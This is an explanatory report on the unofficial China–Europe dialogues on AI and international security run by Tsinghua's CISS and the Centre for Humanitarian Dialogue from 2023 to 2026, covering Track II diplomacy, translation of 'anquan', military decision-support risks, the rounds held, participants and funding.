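# Track II dialogues between China and Europe on AI security

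## What Track II diplomacy is and why it is used for AI security

From 2024 to 2025, Chinese and European experts met four times to discuss how artificial intelligence (AI) affects international security. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a conflict-mediation organisation in Geneva, hosted the meetings. In one exercise, according to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), the participants discussed what could follow if military software misidentified a civilian ship. They came from think tanks, universities, technology companies and international organisations, and none of them could commit a government to anything. Such meetings are usually called Track II diplomacy. Most public information about the China–Europe talks comes from the organisers, who have an interest in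 their success, but an older literature on Track II gives some idea of what to expect.

### The three tracks

Track I is official diplomacy between people authorized to speak for their governments. In Track 1.5, officials meet with outside experts, but the officials usually attend in a private capacity, so what they say does not commit their governments. Track II participants are scholars, analysts, former officials and sometimes company staff, but not serving officials. A primer from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) makes roughly the same distinctions.

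The term "Track II" is not used consistently. Peter Jones of the University of Ottawa, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), says that Track II participants may include officials acting "in their private capacity", but USIP's definition would make such a meeting Track 1.5. The stricter usage is more helpful here, because ideas take more steps to reach a government when no official attends the meeting. "Unofficial" also means different things in different countries. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expected Chinese participants to have closer government connections, on average, than American ones. They saw this as no reason to exclude anyone, but thought it might limit what Chinese participants can say and affect how others interpret it.

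The term "track two" first appeared in print in Davidson and Montville's *Foreign policy according to Freud* (1981), in the winter 1981–82 issue of *Foreign Policy* magazine. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, reasoned that if official diplomacy was track one, unofficial attempts to settle differences could be track two. His *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006) quotes the article's definition, "unofficial, non-structured interaction", which came with considerable optimism about how people respond to goodwill and reasonableness. Jones dates a different, drier definition to 1981, about developing strategies and influencing public opinion. By 1987 Montville had added that track two was "in no way a substitute" for official relations. It was meant to explore possible solutions out of public view and without bargaining, and to prepare public opinion so that leaders could take risks for peace.

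Much of this literature is about wars and their aftermath, in Northern Ireland or between Israelis and Palestinians. China and Europe are not at war, so their AI talks are closer to a smaller group of Track II processes that Jones identifies, which promote security in a region without trying to resolve one conflict. The talks also depend less on goodwill than Montville's approach did. R. David Edelman, an American who has spent seven years in a parallel US–China dialogue on AI, said on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue is based on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Brookings, a Washington think tank, co-hosts that dialogue.

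### How a Track II dialogue works

The standard format is the problem-solving workshop, a small, informal meeting that is one of a series and is often run by an impartial third party. As Jones describes it, participants first step back from long-held positions and examine what underlies the dispute, and only then discuss possible ways forward. The meetings are kept quiet but are not strictly secret. Guest and colleagues recommend holding them in a fairly neutral place, such as Singapore or Switzerland, under something like the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

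Because the talks are private, participants can test ideas without committing to them. When a diplomat proposes something in negotiations, the other side will remember it as an offer, or at least a signal, but a professor can propose the same thing without it being taken as either. Governments keep what Edelman called "total deniability" and can use some of the results or ignore them. He said the format also helps because people in government do not have time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies of every element of a problem.

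Participants also learn how the other side reasons. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), for example, the American experts in the US–China dialogue applied the term "autonomous weapon" to any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once switched on. Their Chinese counterparts, in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), cited a Chinese government paper that would prohibit only "unacceptable" systems. Such a system must have at least five features at once, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it learns in ways people did not predict. Someone with the American definition in mind who hears that China favours a prohibition will expect a far broader one than China is offering. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the exercise was about "understanding why we define things differently"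 as well as agreeing on definitions.

The results then have to reach people with power, a step that specialists call transfer. USIP lists confidential briefings and memos as ways to reach officials, and speeches, interviews and newspaper articles as ways to reach the public. Bureaucracies distrust ideas from outside, so organisers like to invite retired senior officials, whose former colleagues will at least listen to them. In *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015), Jones described a problem with relying on such people, known in the field as the autonomy dilemma. People close to government can pass ideas on but tend to think as the government does, while people further away think more freely but are not known or trusted by officials. He saw no easy answer beyond keeping the discussion from becoming an exchange of official positions.

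Dalia Dassa Kaye's RAND study *Talking to the Enemy* (2007) divides the way Track II dialogues influence policy into three stages, which need not come in order. In "socialization", a small group of influential people gets used to new concepts and to each other. "Filtering" spreads the ideas beyond that group through parliaments, the media and universities. "Policy adjustment" is a tangible change in what a state does. Kaye found a lot of socialization in dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, but uneven filtering and very little dramatic policy change. In some cases, participants came away thinking worse of their adversary.

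A single round of talks can achieve only modest results, because Track II participants cannot bind a state, verify that it follows its experts' recommendations, or enforce them. Governments sometimes explicitly distance themselves from such talks. George Shultz, the former US secretary of state, recalled in the foreword to Jones's book that he had more than once instructed his staff to tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with a Track II initiative. Official statements have similar but milder limits. A commentary in China-US Focus argued that even parallel declarations on AI by Beijing and Washington would be difficult to verify and enforce.

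### Why AI is a hard case

Rivals have long held security dialogues about nuclear weapons, and AI dialogues are constantly compared to them. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how AI differs. States own nuclear weapons, whereas AI, in Edelman's account, is fundamentally a private-sector invention with a lot of help from academia, and no state has a monopoly on it. An agreement between two defence ministries could therefore leave out many of the people who matter. Participants in the China–Europe talks raised the same point, and the CISS summary records a worry that corporate leadership may weaken states' direct control over critical technologies. This is one of the better arguments for Track II. Edelman explained that "intergovernmental" at the United Nations generally means that companies are not invited, whereas an unofficial dialogue can invite them.

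AI also changes faster than governments can follow. Americans have complained of this for years, but Edelman thought it significant to hear the same complaint from Beijing. Rapid change makes any agreement that takes years to negotiate less useful. Yang reported in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), considers a major global convention on military AI unlikely in the short term.

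AI is also dual-use, meaning that the same technology serves civilian and military ends. A model that writes good computer code can also write code for a cyberattack. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) explains that some methods for making AI safer, such as training a model on human feedback, also make it easier to steer and so more useful to whoever has it, including a rival's armed forces. An expert who explains such a method in detail may be giving away a capability. Experts may also unintentionally reveal how advanced their country's systems are or where they are weak. The paper lists lower-risk subjects for the dialogues, such as lessons from regulation, possible routes to a catastrophic accident, and "red lines" that no developer should cross.

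Finally, many government positions on AI are still unformed. Brookings sees this as an advantage for its own dialogue, which could explore new issues before the two governments had fully made up their minds. This fits Jones's observation that Track II ideas are most influential when officials are looking for new approaches. According to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), the Chinese and American heads of state agreed in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but this need not make Track II redundant. Oxford Martin AIGI's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* suggests a division of labour in which governments take up national-security matters, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, and Track II includes approaches that are still emerging or novel.

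Guest and colleagues advised organisers of AI safety dialogues that avoiding a focus on military applications may help, because people tend to see national security as zero-sum. At a planning meeting in October 2023, however, HD's representatives argued for a dialogue on the risks and governance of military AI (CISS, 2023). Guest and colleagues' advice was meant for dialogues in which mostly technical researchers discuss AI systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. It applies less where the danger is that two militaries misread each other, since that danger is hard to reduce without discussing it. According to the China-US Focus commentary, the most productive talks on AI and military security are likely to remain unofficial, provided they stick to practice rather than principles.

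### One Chinese word for safety and security

In these talks, "AI security" means the effects of AI on international security, including its military use and its misuse by states or by non-state actors such as terrorist groups. English speakers usually distinguish it from "AI safety". The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that safety is about things that might fail by themselves, such as aircraft, while security implies an attacker. When the UK's AI Safety Institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English-speaking readers took it as a change of priorities.

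Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", as German does with *Sicherheit*. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that *anquan* can refer to catastrophic accidents with advanced AI, the protection of AI systems from hackers, or the control of politically sensitive content. Translators therefore have to choose between the two English words, and Sheehan writes "safety/security" when the context does not make clear which is meant.

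Context sometimes shows what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party called for oversight systems to ensure AI *anquan*, which its official English version translated as "safety". Sheehan noted that the clause appeared in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and biological hazards, while the party addressed AI-generated content in a separate section. He concluded that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though exactly which threats remained unclear.

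The same ambiguity runs through the English names of the China–Europe talks, which makes them weak evidence of what people discussed there. CISS called the 2023 planning meeting a dialogue on "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance". The fourth round, in Munich, had a session on "AI Safety", according to CISS's *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By June 2026, CISS (2026) was referring to a "Track II Dialogue on AI Safety and Governance". The change could reflect a shift away from military questions and towards accidents, but it could equally be a translator's habit. CISS's bilingual *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) translates *anquan* as "safety" in the name of a Chinese governance framework and as "security" in the phrase "peace and security".

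### The military vocabulary

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that analyses data and recommends actions to a human, in this case a military commander. It might sort through radar tracks and camera images and propose which objects to treat as hostile. Unlike an autonomous weapon, it leaves the decision to the human. How well that decision serves as a check on the system depends partly on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. An officer under time pressure may approve whatever the system recommends.

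Suppose that such a system was trained on too few examples of fishing boats and labels one as a naval vessel. The officer on duty has two minutes, trusts the label and orders warning shots. The boat's home state interprets this as an armed attack on civilians and sends warships. Neither government wanted a confrontation, so this is unintended escalation, in which a crisis grows worse through accident, error or misreading. The American experts' glossary defines it as a state crossing a line that another party considers significant, when it either did not mean to cross that line or did not foresee that it would. Because the line may exist only in the other side's mind, better software would remove only some of the risk. The CISS summary recommends slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people have room to judge, but notes that urgent situations may leave little time for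 this.

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, such as advance notice or a permanent point of contact, that makes one state less likely to misread what another is doing. It need not limit weapons. For example, India and Pakistan notify each other of ballistic missile flight tests so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. Kaye reports that this idea came up in Track II forums before the two governments adopted it. But she also found that both countries' intelligence services were hostile to measures that would require more openness about military budgets and doctrine.

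Applying the idea to AI takes some work. The China-US Focus commentary questions the value of a hotline for AI incidents, given how past crisis channels between China and the United States have performed. Knowing what to report is also harder with AI. A missile test is a single event that the other side can observe, but outsiders cannot see a bad recommendation inside a command post. Even the state whose software produced the recommendation may not find out until after shots have been fired.

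## The China–Europe dialogue from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, HD proposed talks with CISS on military AI, which was the main subject of the second, third and fourth rounds. In February 2026 the participants turned to the misuse of advanced AI by non-state actors, and by June CISS was using a different name for the dialogue. Most of what outsiders know about the individual meetings comes from CISS's website, which published a short readout of every round except the first, five to fifteen days after the meeting. HD has mostly published only a few sentences about the dialogue in its annual reports.

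| Meeting | Date | Place | Size | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meeting | 24 October 2023 | Unknown | 10 people named | HD's proposal for talks on military AI; how China and the EU govern AI |
| First round | Between January and mid-May 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably categories of risk and shared concerns |
| Second round | 13 May 2024 | Online | Unknown | AI decision support and escalation; land and sea scenarios |
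| Third round | 8 September 2024 | Seoul | Unknown | Scenarios and ways to reduce risk; "responsible military AI" |
| Fourth round | 12 February 2025 | Munich | More than 30 | AI in modern conflict; CBMs; AI safety |
| Fifth round | 10 February 2026 | Munich | More than 20 | Misuse of advanced AI by non-state actors |
| Preparatory meeting | 17 June 2026 | Geneva | Unknown | Plans for a "Dialogue on AI Safety and Governance" |

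### The planning meeting and the missing first round

The planning meeting was small, and everyone CISS named from outside China worked for HD. The two organisations were working out whether to start a dialogue. In the first session, HD's representatives argued for a dialogue on military AI. The second session was much broader. The two sides compared how China and the European Union govern AI and discussed what a global mechanism might look like. China had just released its Global AI Governance Initiative, and the UK was about to host the first global AI Safety Summit. CISS reported an agreement to strengthen communication and encourage cooperation between China and the EU, but did not report a specific answer to HD's proposal. By the following May, the two organisations were running talks on the subject HD had proposed.

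Neither host appears to have published a readout of the first round in English or Chinese. The round probably took place between January and mid-May 2024, because CISS numbered the meeting of 13 May 2024 as the second and the organisers' summary dates the series of four dialogues to 2024 and 2025. CISS may instead have counted the October 2023 meeting as the first round, if the summary is imprecise about dates. This is less likely, because HD was still arguing for a dialogue that October, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *HD’s impact in 2024* (2025) says that HD set up the China–Europe platform in 2024 and convened "several rounds" that year.

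The location of the AI talks is also unknown. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) wrote that its China–Europe dialogues in 2024 met in places including Abu Dhabi, Istanbul and Beijing. But those dialogues also covered arms control and nuclear risks, and HD did not say which subjects were discussed in which city.

The only thing the organisers have said about the content is that the series began by sorting AI-related security risks into categories and identifying shared concerns. CISS's summary uses four categories, which may or may not date from the first round. The first is technical weakness, such as biased training data or data tampered with by an attacker. The second is human error, including automation bias. The third is problems in use, when a system misreads a real situation or a deepfake inflames one. The fourth is the effect on relations between states, which might become more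 willing to use force and trust each other less. The categories are useful because they call for different remedies. Better testing may fix a biased system, for example, but will do little to reduce distrust between states.

### Three rounds on military AI

The second round was held online in one afternoon and covered AI decision support "leading to unexpected escalation" (CISS, 2024). Participants first discussed how military commanders use AI in decision-making and what might cause a crisis to escalate. They then split into groups to work through a land scenario and a sea scenario, both set in peacetime, and looked for confidence-building measures that could reduce the risk. The peacetime setting made the question harder in one respect, because participants had to explain how a software error could start a conflict rather than just worsen one. CISS listed the topics but reported no conclusions.

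According to CISS (2024), experts at the third round, in Seoul, grouped the causes of accidents, miscalculation and escalation into technical, human and strategic factors. They concluded that reducing the risk would require safer technology, more capacity-building, better strategic decision-making and greater transparency. Few people on either side would object to these measures, and CISS did not indicate which one the experts would put first or who would have to carry them out.

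In the second half of the day, the participants turned from software that advises people to weapons that use AI. They discussed who is responsible for what such a weapon does, what standards it should meet when identifying targets, and "human-in-the-loop" mechanisms, which require a person to take part in the decision. CISS reported that both sides thought AI weapons might change how wars are fought but not the basic principles of the laws of war. It then listed several recommendations, including stricter standards for identifying targets and jointly written norms for AI weapons. The recommendations begin with "We should", so it is unclear whether the Europeans endorsed them or CISS was giving its own view.

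The choice of Seoul for a meeting of Chinese and European experts may be connected to the second summit in the international series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which South Korea also hosted. The summit took place in early September 2024 (Lajoš, *REAIM 2024*) and drew more than two thousand experts from over 90 countries (Just Security, *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit*, 2024). Earlier that year, HD had helped prepare for it by running forecasting exercises in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago with officials from more than 50 countries. CISS did not give the summit as its reason for choosing Seoul, but the theme of the afternoon, "responsible military AI", is almost the same as the summit's title.

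More than 30 scholars attended the fourth round, in Munich, which had three sessions. In the first, CISS reported, both sides recognised that militaries already use AI widely in intelligence analysis, cyber warfare and autonomous weapons, and that countries would have to adapt their security strategies. The second covered CBMs for every stage of an AI system's life, from design and deployment to use and incident handling. Such measures would go further than hotlines or notifications, because states would discuss a system before it entered service. The experts also discussed setting common "risk boundaries", but CISS did not report where anyone wanted to draw them.

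The third session, on AI safety, covered existing safety measures in China and Europe, the reliability of AI systems in international security, and the possibility of shared safety standards. In hindsight it looks like a step towards the broader agenda of 2026, though it was only one of three sessions and was partly about security uses of AI.

In the summary, written after the first four rounds, the organisers describe them as a progression from categories of risk, through scenarios, to concrete proposals for CBMs and governance. The readouts show a similar but less orderly shift in emphasis. Participants were already discussing both scenarios and CBMs in the second round, and they returned to scenarios in the third. CBMs had a full session in the fourth. The only evidence for the first stage is the organisers' own account.

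### "China-EU" or "China-Europe"

CISS called the second and third rounds the "China-EU Dialogue", which could give the impression that the European Union took part. Its readouts do not name any EU institution as a host or participant. HD is a Swiss foundation, and Switzerland is not in the EU. The European institutions CISS named at the second round were two Dutch universities and two Swedish research institutes. The only European participant it named at the third was an HD adviser who gave an opening address.

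The change of title is most likely due to translation. CISS's *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告* (2026), the Chinese version of the summary, calls the two sides *Zhong-Ou*. *Zhong* means China, and *Ou* can be short for either Europe or the European Union. By the fourth round CISS had settled on "China-Europe" in English, which is also HD's name for the series. "China-Europe" is the better name because one of the main speakers in Munich came from the University of Edinburgh, and the UK left the EU in 2020. CISS noted at that meeting that three earlier rounds had taken place, so the new title did not mark a new series.

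### The change of subject in the fifth round

The hosts stayed in touch during the year between the fourth and fifth rounds. In November 2025, CISS (2025) reported a "China-Europe Strategic Dialogue" with HD on political relations, economic cooperation and security. HD also held China–Europe meetings in Beijing, The Hague and Berlin during 2025, mostly about nuclear risks.

HD also continued its work on military AI, but with a different group. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Mitigating War, Pursuing Peace* (2026), military and foreign-ministry officials from 12 states met in Geneva in September 2025 to discuss the risk of escalation from AI decision-support systems. HD wrote that issues from this meeting "fed into" the consideration of AI in the China–Europe dialogue. The public record does not make clear how, since the fourth round had taken place seven months before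 the meeting and the fifth was not about decision support. HD may have meant the broader China–Europe talks, or conversations that nobody has described publicly.

The AI dialogue resumed in Munich on 10 February 2026 with two sessions on non-state actors. According to CISS (2026), the first covered how such actors might misuse advanced AI, how to assess the risk, and how it changes as models improve. In the second, on possible responses, participants compared Chinese and European policy documents, then discussed domestic technical tools and regulation and the international roles of the United Nations and regional organisations. They also considered how a system for monitoring and reporting AI incidents might work. CISS reported no conclusions from either session.

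The participants also discussed whether open and closed models create different risks. A company that keeps a model closed runs it on computers it controls, so it can watch for suspicious requests and cut off users. If the company publishes the model for download, a criminal group can run it privately and try to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take the model back. However, outside researchers can examine open models, and users don't depend on one supplier. CISS did not report which side argued for what.

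This difference also affects incident reporting. The operator of a closed model may be able to spot and report attempted misuse before anyone is hurt. With an open model, the first person to notice may be the victim, who may not know that AI was involved. A reporting system that relied on developers would therefore miss many of the open-model cases that people worry about. Catching those cases would require information from police, security firms and the organisations under attack, and some of them would be reluctant to share it with a foreign government.

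The earlier rounds dealt with dangers from the two sides' own armed forces, or from others like them. Participants might have to say something about how their country's commanders use AI to discuss these dangers in any detail. A terrorist group with a capable model threatens both China and Europe, and neither side has to defend its own army's behaviour when discussing it. This focus also fits Guest and colleagues' advice to keep AI safety dialogues away from military subjects. But the experts put aside the problem HD had originally wanted to address, two militaries misreading each other, while their proposals on it were still general.

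The hosts have not explained the change. One strong hint in the public record is that the parallel US–China dialogue took up the same subject the next day. CISS (2026) reported that Chinese and American experts met in Munich on 11–12 February to discuss misuse by non-state actors, the meaning of "loss of control" and ways of ranking AI risks. CISS hosts both dialogues, so its experts could plausibly have prepared one topic for both meetings. A loss of interest in military AI at HD is a less convincing explanation, since in 2025 HD held the Geneva meeting and convened the first bilateral expert dialogue on military AI governance between South Korea and Japan.

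The two dialogues had met back to back before. CISS (2025) reported that the twelfth US–China round began in Munich on 13 February 2025, the day after the fourth China–Europe round. China Daily had announced that the US–China round would be held on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of politicians, officials and security experts. The arrangement saves the Chinese participants a trip and puts both groups close to people they might want to brief. It may also tie the China–Europe talks to the schedule and, judging by 2026, perhaps the agenda of other meetings.

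The organisers' joint summary covers only the first four rounds, perhaps because the fifth took place too late to include. The English version is dated April 2026, two months after the fifth round. The Chinese title includes the word *jieduanxing*, meaning that the report covers one stage of a longer process, which suggests that the hosts regard the military rounds as a completed stage.

### A new name in Geneva

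CISS and HD met again in Geneva on 17 June 2026. A CISS delegation was in the city for UN consultations on military AI, which ended that day, and a UNIDIR conference that began the next day. The delegation also met separately with Brookings. CISS described the Brookings meeting as "intersessional", meaning between two rounds of an existing dialogue, and the HD meeting as "preparatory", for a "China-Europe Track II Dialogue on AI Safety and Governance".

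The earlier name was "Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security". Because *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", the word "safety" in the new name is weak evidence of a change in focus, and the Chinese name could even be close to that of the 2023 planning meeting. Translation is a less likely explanation for the removal of "international". Together with the agenda of the fifth round, this removal suggests that the hosts want to discuss AI risks in general, with military use as only one topic or perhaps not included at all.

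It is also unclear whether "preparatory" refers to a new dialogue or to the sixth round of the old one. CISS wrote that participants in the Geneva meetings discussed how to "further advance the two dialogue mechanisms", which suggests the old dialogue will continue, and it did not announce that the old one had ended. It has not published an agenda, date or participant list for the next meeting.

No account of a further round had appeared by early December 2026. CISS has usually posted its readouts within about two weeks, so this is evidence that the new dialogue had not yet met, though fairly weak evidence because the first round apparently never got a readout.

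## Who organises the dialogue, who attends and what keeps it going

CISS is a Chinese think tank with its own views on AI and security, and it brings a fairly stable team of Chinese experts to the dialogue. HD is a mediator that brings in European participants but does not speak for Europe. No European think tank has a role equivalent to that of CISS, which is probably one reason most of the public record comes from Beijing.

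### A think tank and a mediator

CISS opened in November 2018 and set up a group of experts on AI and international security the following year. It also does commissioned research for the Chinese government and lists the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance among its clients. This gives ideas from the talks a direct route to officials. But a think tank that wants more commissions also has a reason to stay close to official positions, which is the autonomy dilemma Jones described.

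Contact with officials goes both ways. According to CISS, when its delegation visited Geneva in June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, briefed members on official positions and encouraged academics to keep taking part in international policy discussions. Europeans in the dialogue can reasonably assume that their Chinese counterparts know the Chinese government's positions, but it is harder to tell when a Chinese expert is giving a personal opinion.

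The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) is much larger than CISS's AI project. It reports that it had 348 staff and 64 active projects in 2025. Most of its work has nothing to do with AI. In the Central African Republic, for example, it negotiated with the commanders of armed groups so that health workers could vaccinate children. HD has worked in China since 2008. Its China programme also brings together Chinese and American experts, and its *Northeast Asia* page lists "rules of the road" for military AI among their subjects.

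When the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) proposed the talks to CISS, it had already spent two years consulting experts on a draft code of conduct for military systems that use AI. The experts included academics and former officials from China and the United States, and an international group from Europe and Latin America.

HD also needs good relations with Beijing for its other China work. In 2025 it provided training and other help to a mediation organisation in Hong Kong that HD describes as affiliated with the Chinese government. HD also depends on European governments for money, so these ties do not make it partial to China. But a mediator needs both sides to keep coming back, so HD is unlikely to publish an account of the talks that would embarrass either of them.

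### Who pays

Neither host has said who pays for the dialogue. HD had an income of 46.1 million Swiss francs in 2025. Denmark, Luxembourg, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland gave core support, which HD can spend as it sees fit. The European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Canada, Australia and private donors also gave significant amounts.

The China programme accounted for 4% of HD's operational spending that year, probably less than two million francs. This covered all the programme's work, including talks on nuclear weapons and maritime security. HD's Digital Conflict team, which works on AI, cyber operations and social media, accounted for another 8% and may have contributed to the dialogue. A dialogue that meets once or twice a year is probably a small part of either budget.

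Most of HD's funding is for particular projects, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Our donors* page, so one government or foundation may be paying for the AI talks. HD could also be using its core funds. These would make it easier for the series to survive a long gap, such as the year between the fourth and fifth rounds, because project grants usually have an end date and a donor who expects results. Chinese participants might also see the talks differently if the EU or a European defence ministry were paying for them.

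CISS's share of the costs is also unknown, as is whether it pays for its own team's travel. Slightly more is public about the US–China dialogue. CISS (2023) named the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, as a co-host of the eighth round, and the foundation's founder, Andrew Forrest, made closing remarks at the twelfth. No outside organisation has a similar public role in the China–Europe series, though co-hosting does not prove that Minderoo funded the US–China one.

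### Who attends

CISS listed the participants' institutions for the second round. It named some individuals for later rounds, but only a minority of those who came to Munich. The table shows the institutions CISS has linked to participants in rounds two to five, excluding HD staff.

| Type | From China | From Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Tsinghua; Peking; Tongji; China University of Political Science and Law | Leiden; Amsterdam; Edinburgh |
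| Think tanks | CISS; Shanghai Institutes for International Studies | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute |
| Military and defence bodies | National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), including two former staff | Swedish Defence Research Agency |
| Technology companies | None named | None named |

The two defence bodies make the "Track II" label slightly uncertain. The National Defense University belongs to China's armed forces, and the Swedish agency is part of its country's government. CISS gave no names or ranks for their participants in the second round. If these were serving officers or government employees, the meeting might count as Track 1.5 under the stricter definition. The hosts seem not to have seen them as official representatives, because the hosts' summary recommends inviting people from defence and foreign-policy institutions as observers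 in future.

At the third round, in Seoul, CISS named Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, whom it described as former staff of the National Defense University. Former military scholars are useful in such a dialogue because they know how commanders work and are at less risk of seeming to speak for the armed forces. They may also find it easier to travel abroad than serving officers, who could have joined the second round remotely.

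Lawyers are prominent among the named participants. Li Qiang directs an institute of military law at the China University of Political Science and Law, and Nehal Bhuta is a professor of international law at Edinburgh. Neil Davison, HD's adviser on AI and emerging technologies, came from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which is concerned with the laws of war. *AI's use deserves a humanitarian view* (Davison, 2023) set out the ICRC's perspective for a security forum in Beijing, about half a year before he moderated the second round for HD.

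By contrast, CISS has not identified any participant as an engineer who builds AI systems. The hosts' summary says that technology companies were represented, but neither host has named them. This gap matters because a lawyer can explain who is responsible when software mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, but may not know why it made the mistake or whether testing could have caught it. CISS has said more about company involvement in the US–China dialogue, reporting that Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, an American AI company, chaired a session of the twelfth round. The summary of the China–Europe talks also mentions international organisations, which could include HD itself, since the summary calls HD one.

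### The regulars

Several people on the Chinese side have taken part repeatedly. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, attended the planning meeting, moderated the second round with Davison, spoke at the third and opened the fifth alongside HD. Chen Qi, another deputy director, gave opening and closing remarks at the fourth round and closing remarks at the fifth. Among the experts from outside CISS, Li Qiang attended the planning meeting and the third and fourth rounds, and Qi Haotian, who studies international security at Peking University, attended the third and fourth. Xiao, Li, Qi and Zhang Ling were all in the delegation that met HD in Geneva in June 2026.

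Much of this team is connected to a single university, Tsinghua. Xiao is also vice dean of its Institute for AI International Governance. The institute's dean, Xue Lan, gave one of the talks in Munich in 2025 and sits on CISS's academic committee. These ties make it easier to keep a team together, but the range of Chinese opinion in the dialogue may be narrower than one would expect from the number of institutions taking part.

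HD's representatives have changed more. At the 2023 planning meeting, according to CISS, Adam Cooper and Netta Goussac argued for a dialogue on military AI, but CISS did not name either as a participant in any later round. Davison moderated sessions in the second and fourth rounds, and Linda van der Horst, from HD's China programme, spoke at the third and fourth. At the fifth, Niu Qiyang, HD's China country director, gave the opening and closing remarks for HD.

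Having the same people return matters more than usual here because newcomers cannot read a detailed public record of earlier rounds. Someone who joined in 2026 has to ask those who were in Seoul which proposals the other side disliked and how strongly. Repeated attendance also matters for the stage of influence that Kaye called socialization. The Chinese regulars have had time for this, but nobody has published enough European names to show whether the Europeans have too.

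### Who "Europe" is

Bhuta, who attended the fourth round, is the only European expert from outside HD whom CISS has named in its readouts of the dialogue. The European institutions it has listed are in the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. None is in France or Germany, which have some of Europe's largest armed forces, or in a country bordering Russia. CISS left most participants unnamed, so French, German or Polish experts may well have attended, but the public record does not show that the European side was a cross-section of the continent.

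The same hosts have been much more open about who attended another meeting, their "China-Europe Strategic Dialogue" in November 2025. CISS named Pierre Vimont, formerly the top civil servant in the EU's diplomatic service; Peter Wennink, a former chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for producing advanced chips; and an analyst from the EU's Institute for Security Studies. HD can evidently attract senior Europeans. Perhaps the experts in the AI talks asked for more privacy because the subject was military, or perhaps CISS thought its readers would not recognise them.

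An EU body, the Institute for Security Studies, also helps to convene unofficial talks with China among a separate group of legal experts, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Sino-European Expert Working Group on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024). In the AI dialogue, no European institution has a public duty to collect the Europeans' views, publish them or take them to Brussels. Brussels would in any case be only part of the audience, because European armed forces answer to national governments and the UK is outside the EU. European participants who want to influence how militaries use AI must therefore approach several defence ministries themselves, whereas CISS already works for the Chinese foreign ministry.

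### How the meetings run

The hosts run the meetings together, and Xiao and Davison both moderated the second round. Small groups, like the ones that worked on the scenarios, help because people who would read out a prepared position to thirty others may be more willing to think aloud in a group of six.

The fourth round was a more formal conference. Each host gave opening remarks and reviewed earlier rounds, and each of the three sessions began with two presentations. HD staff moderated or co-moderated every session, but according to CISS, five of the six main speakers were Chinese. Only the session on confidence-building measures paired a Chinese speaker, Li, with a European one, Bhuta. Unless CISS left out some European speakers, the Chinese side supplied most of the prepared material and the Europeans mainly responded to it. That might have suited Europeans who had come to learn what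 Chinese experts thought, but it would also have given the Chinese side more influence over how the discussion began.

Some of the work happens between rounds. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue wrote that its 2024 China–Europe dialogues included developing research papers and scenarios, but the hosts appear to have published no joint paper from the AI series apart from their summary. Chinese experts also meet among themselves. In January 2026, four weeks before the fifth round, CISS (2026) brought together nearly 30 of them, including some from the National Defense University, for a forum on AI and international security. One of its four sessions covered how terrorists and criminals might exploit AI, later the subject of the Munich round.

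The forum adds to the evidence that CISS had prepared the new topic at home before discussing it with Europeans and then Americans, although CISS did not call the forum a rehearsal. No similar meeting of the European experts is on record. If they did not have one, they probably arrived with individual opinions, while at least some of the Chinese experts had already discussed the topic with each other.

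Neither host has published a confidentiality rule for the dialogue. In its readouts, CISS describes what "experts" or "both sides" thought without attributing opinions to individuals, which would fit the Chatham House rule. But the full rule also forbids revealing who attended, so CISS could have named participants only if the group had agreed to it or was using a looser version. HD says it keeps a low public profile to give discreet processes a better chance of success, and that it has to leave some results out of its annual reports. Its silence about a meeting is therefore poor evidence of whether anything important happened there.

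### Travelling with other meetings

The hosts have held most of their in-person AI meetings alongside other events. The clearest example is the Seoul round, held the day before the REAIM summit opened there. CISS (2024) reported organising a group of Chinese experts to attend the summit at the invitation of South Korea's foreign ministry. On 10 September it held its own session there, with speakers from HD, Peking University and Li's university. This makes it much more likely that the hosts chose Seoul because of the summit.

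The experts at the public session thought that AI's risks to international security came mainly from the technology, how people apply it, and people themselves. These sources resemble the technical, human and strategic factors from the closed meeting two days earlier, which suggests that CISS used similar material at both events.

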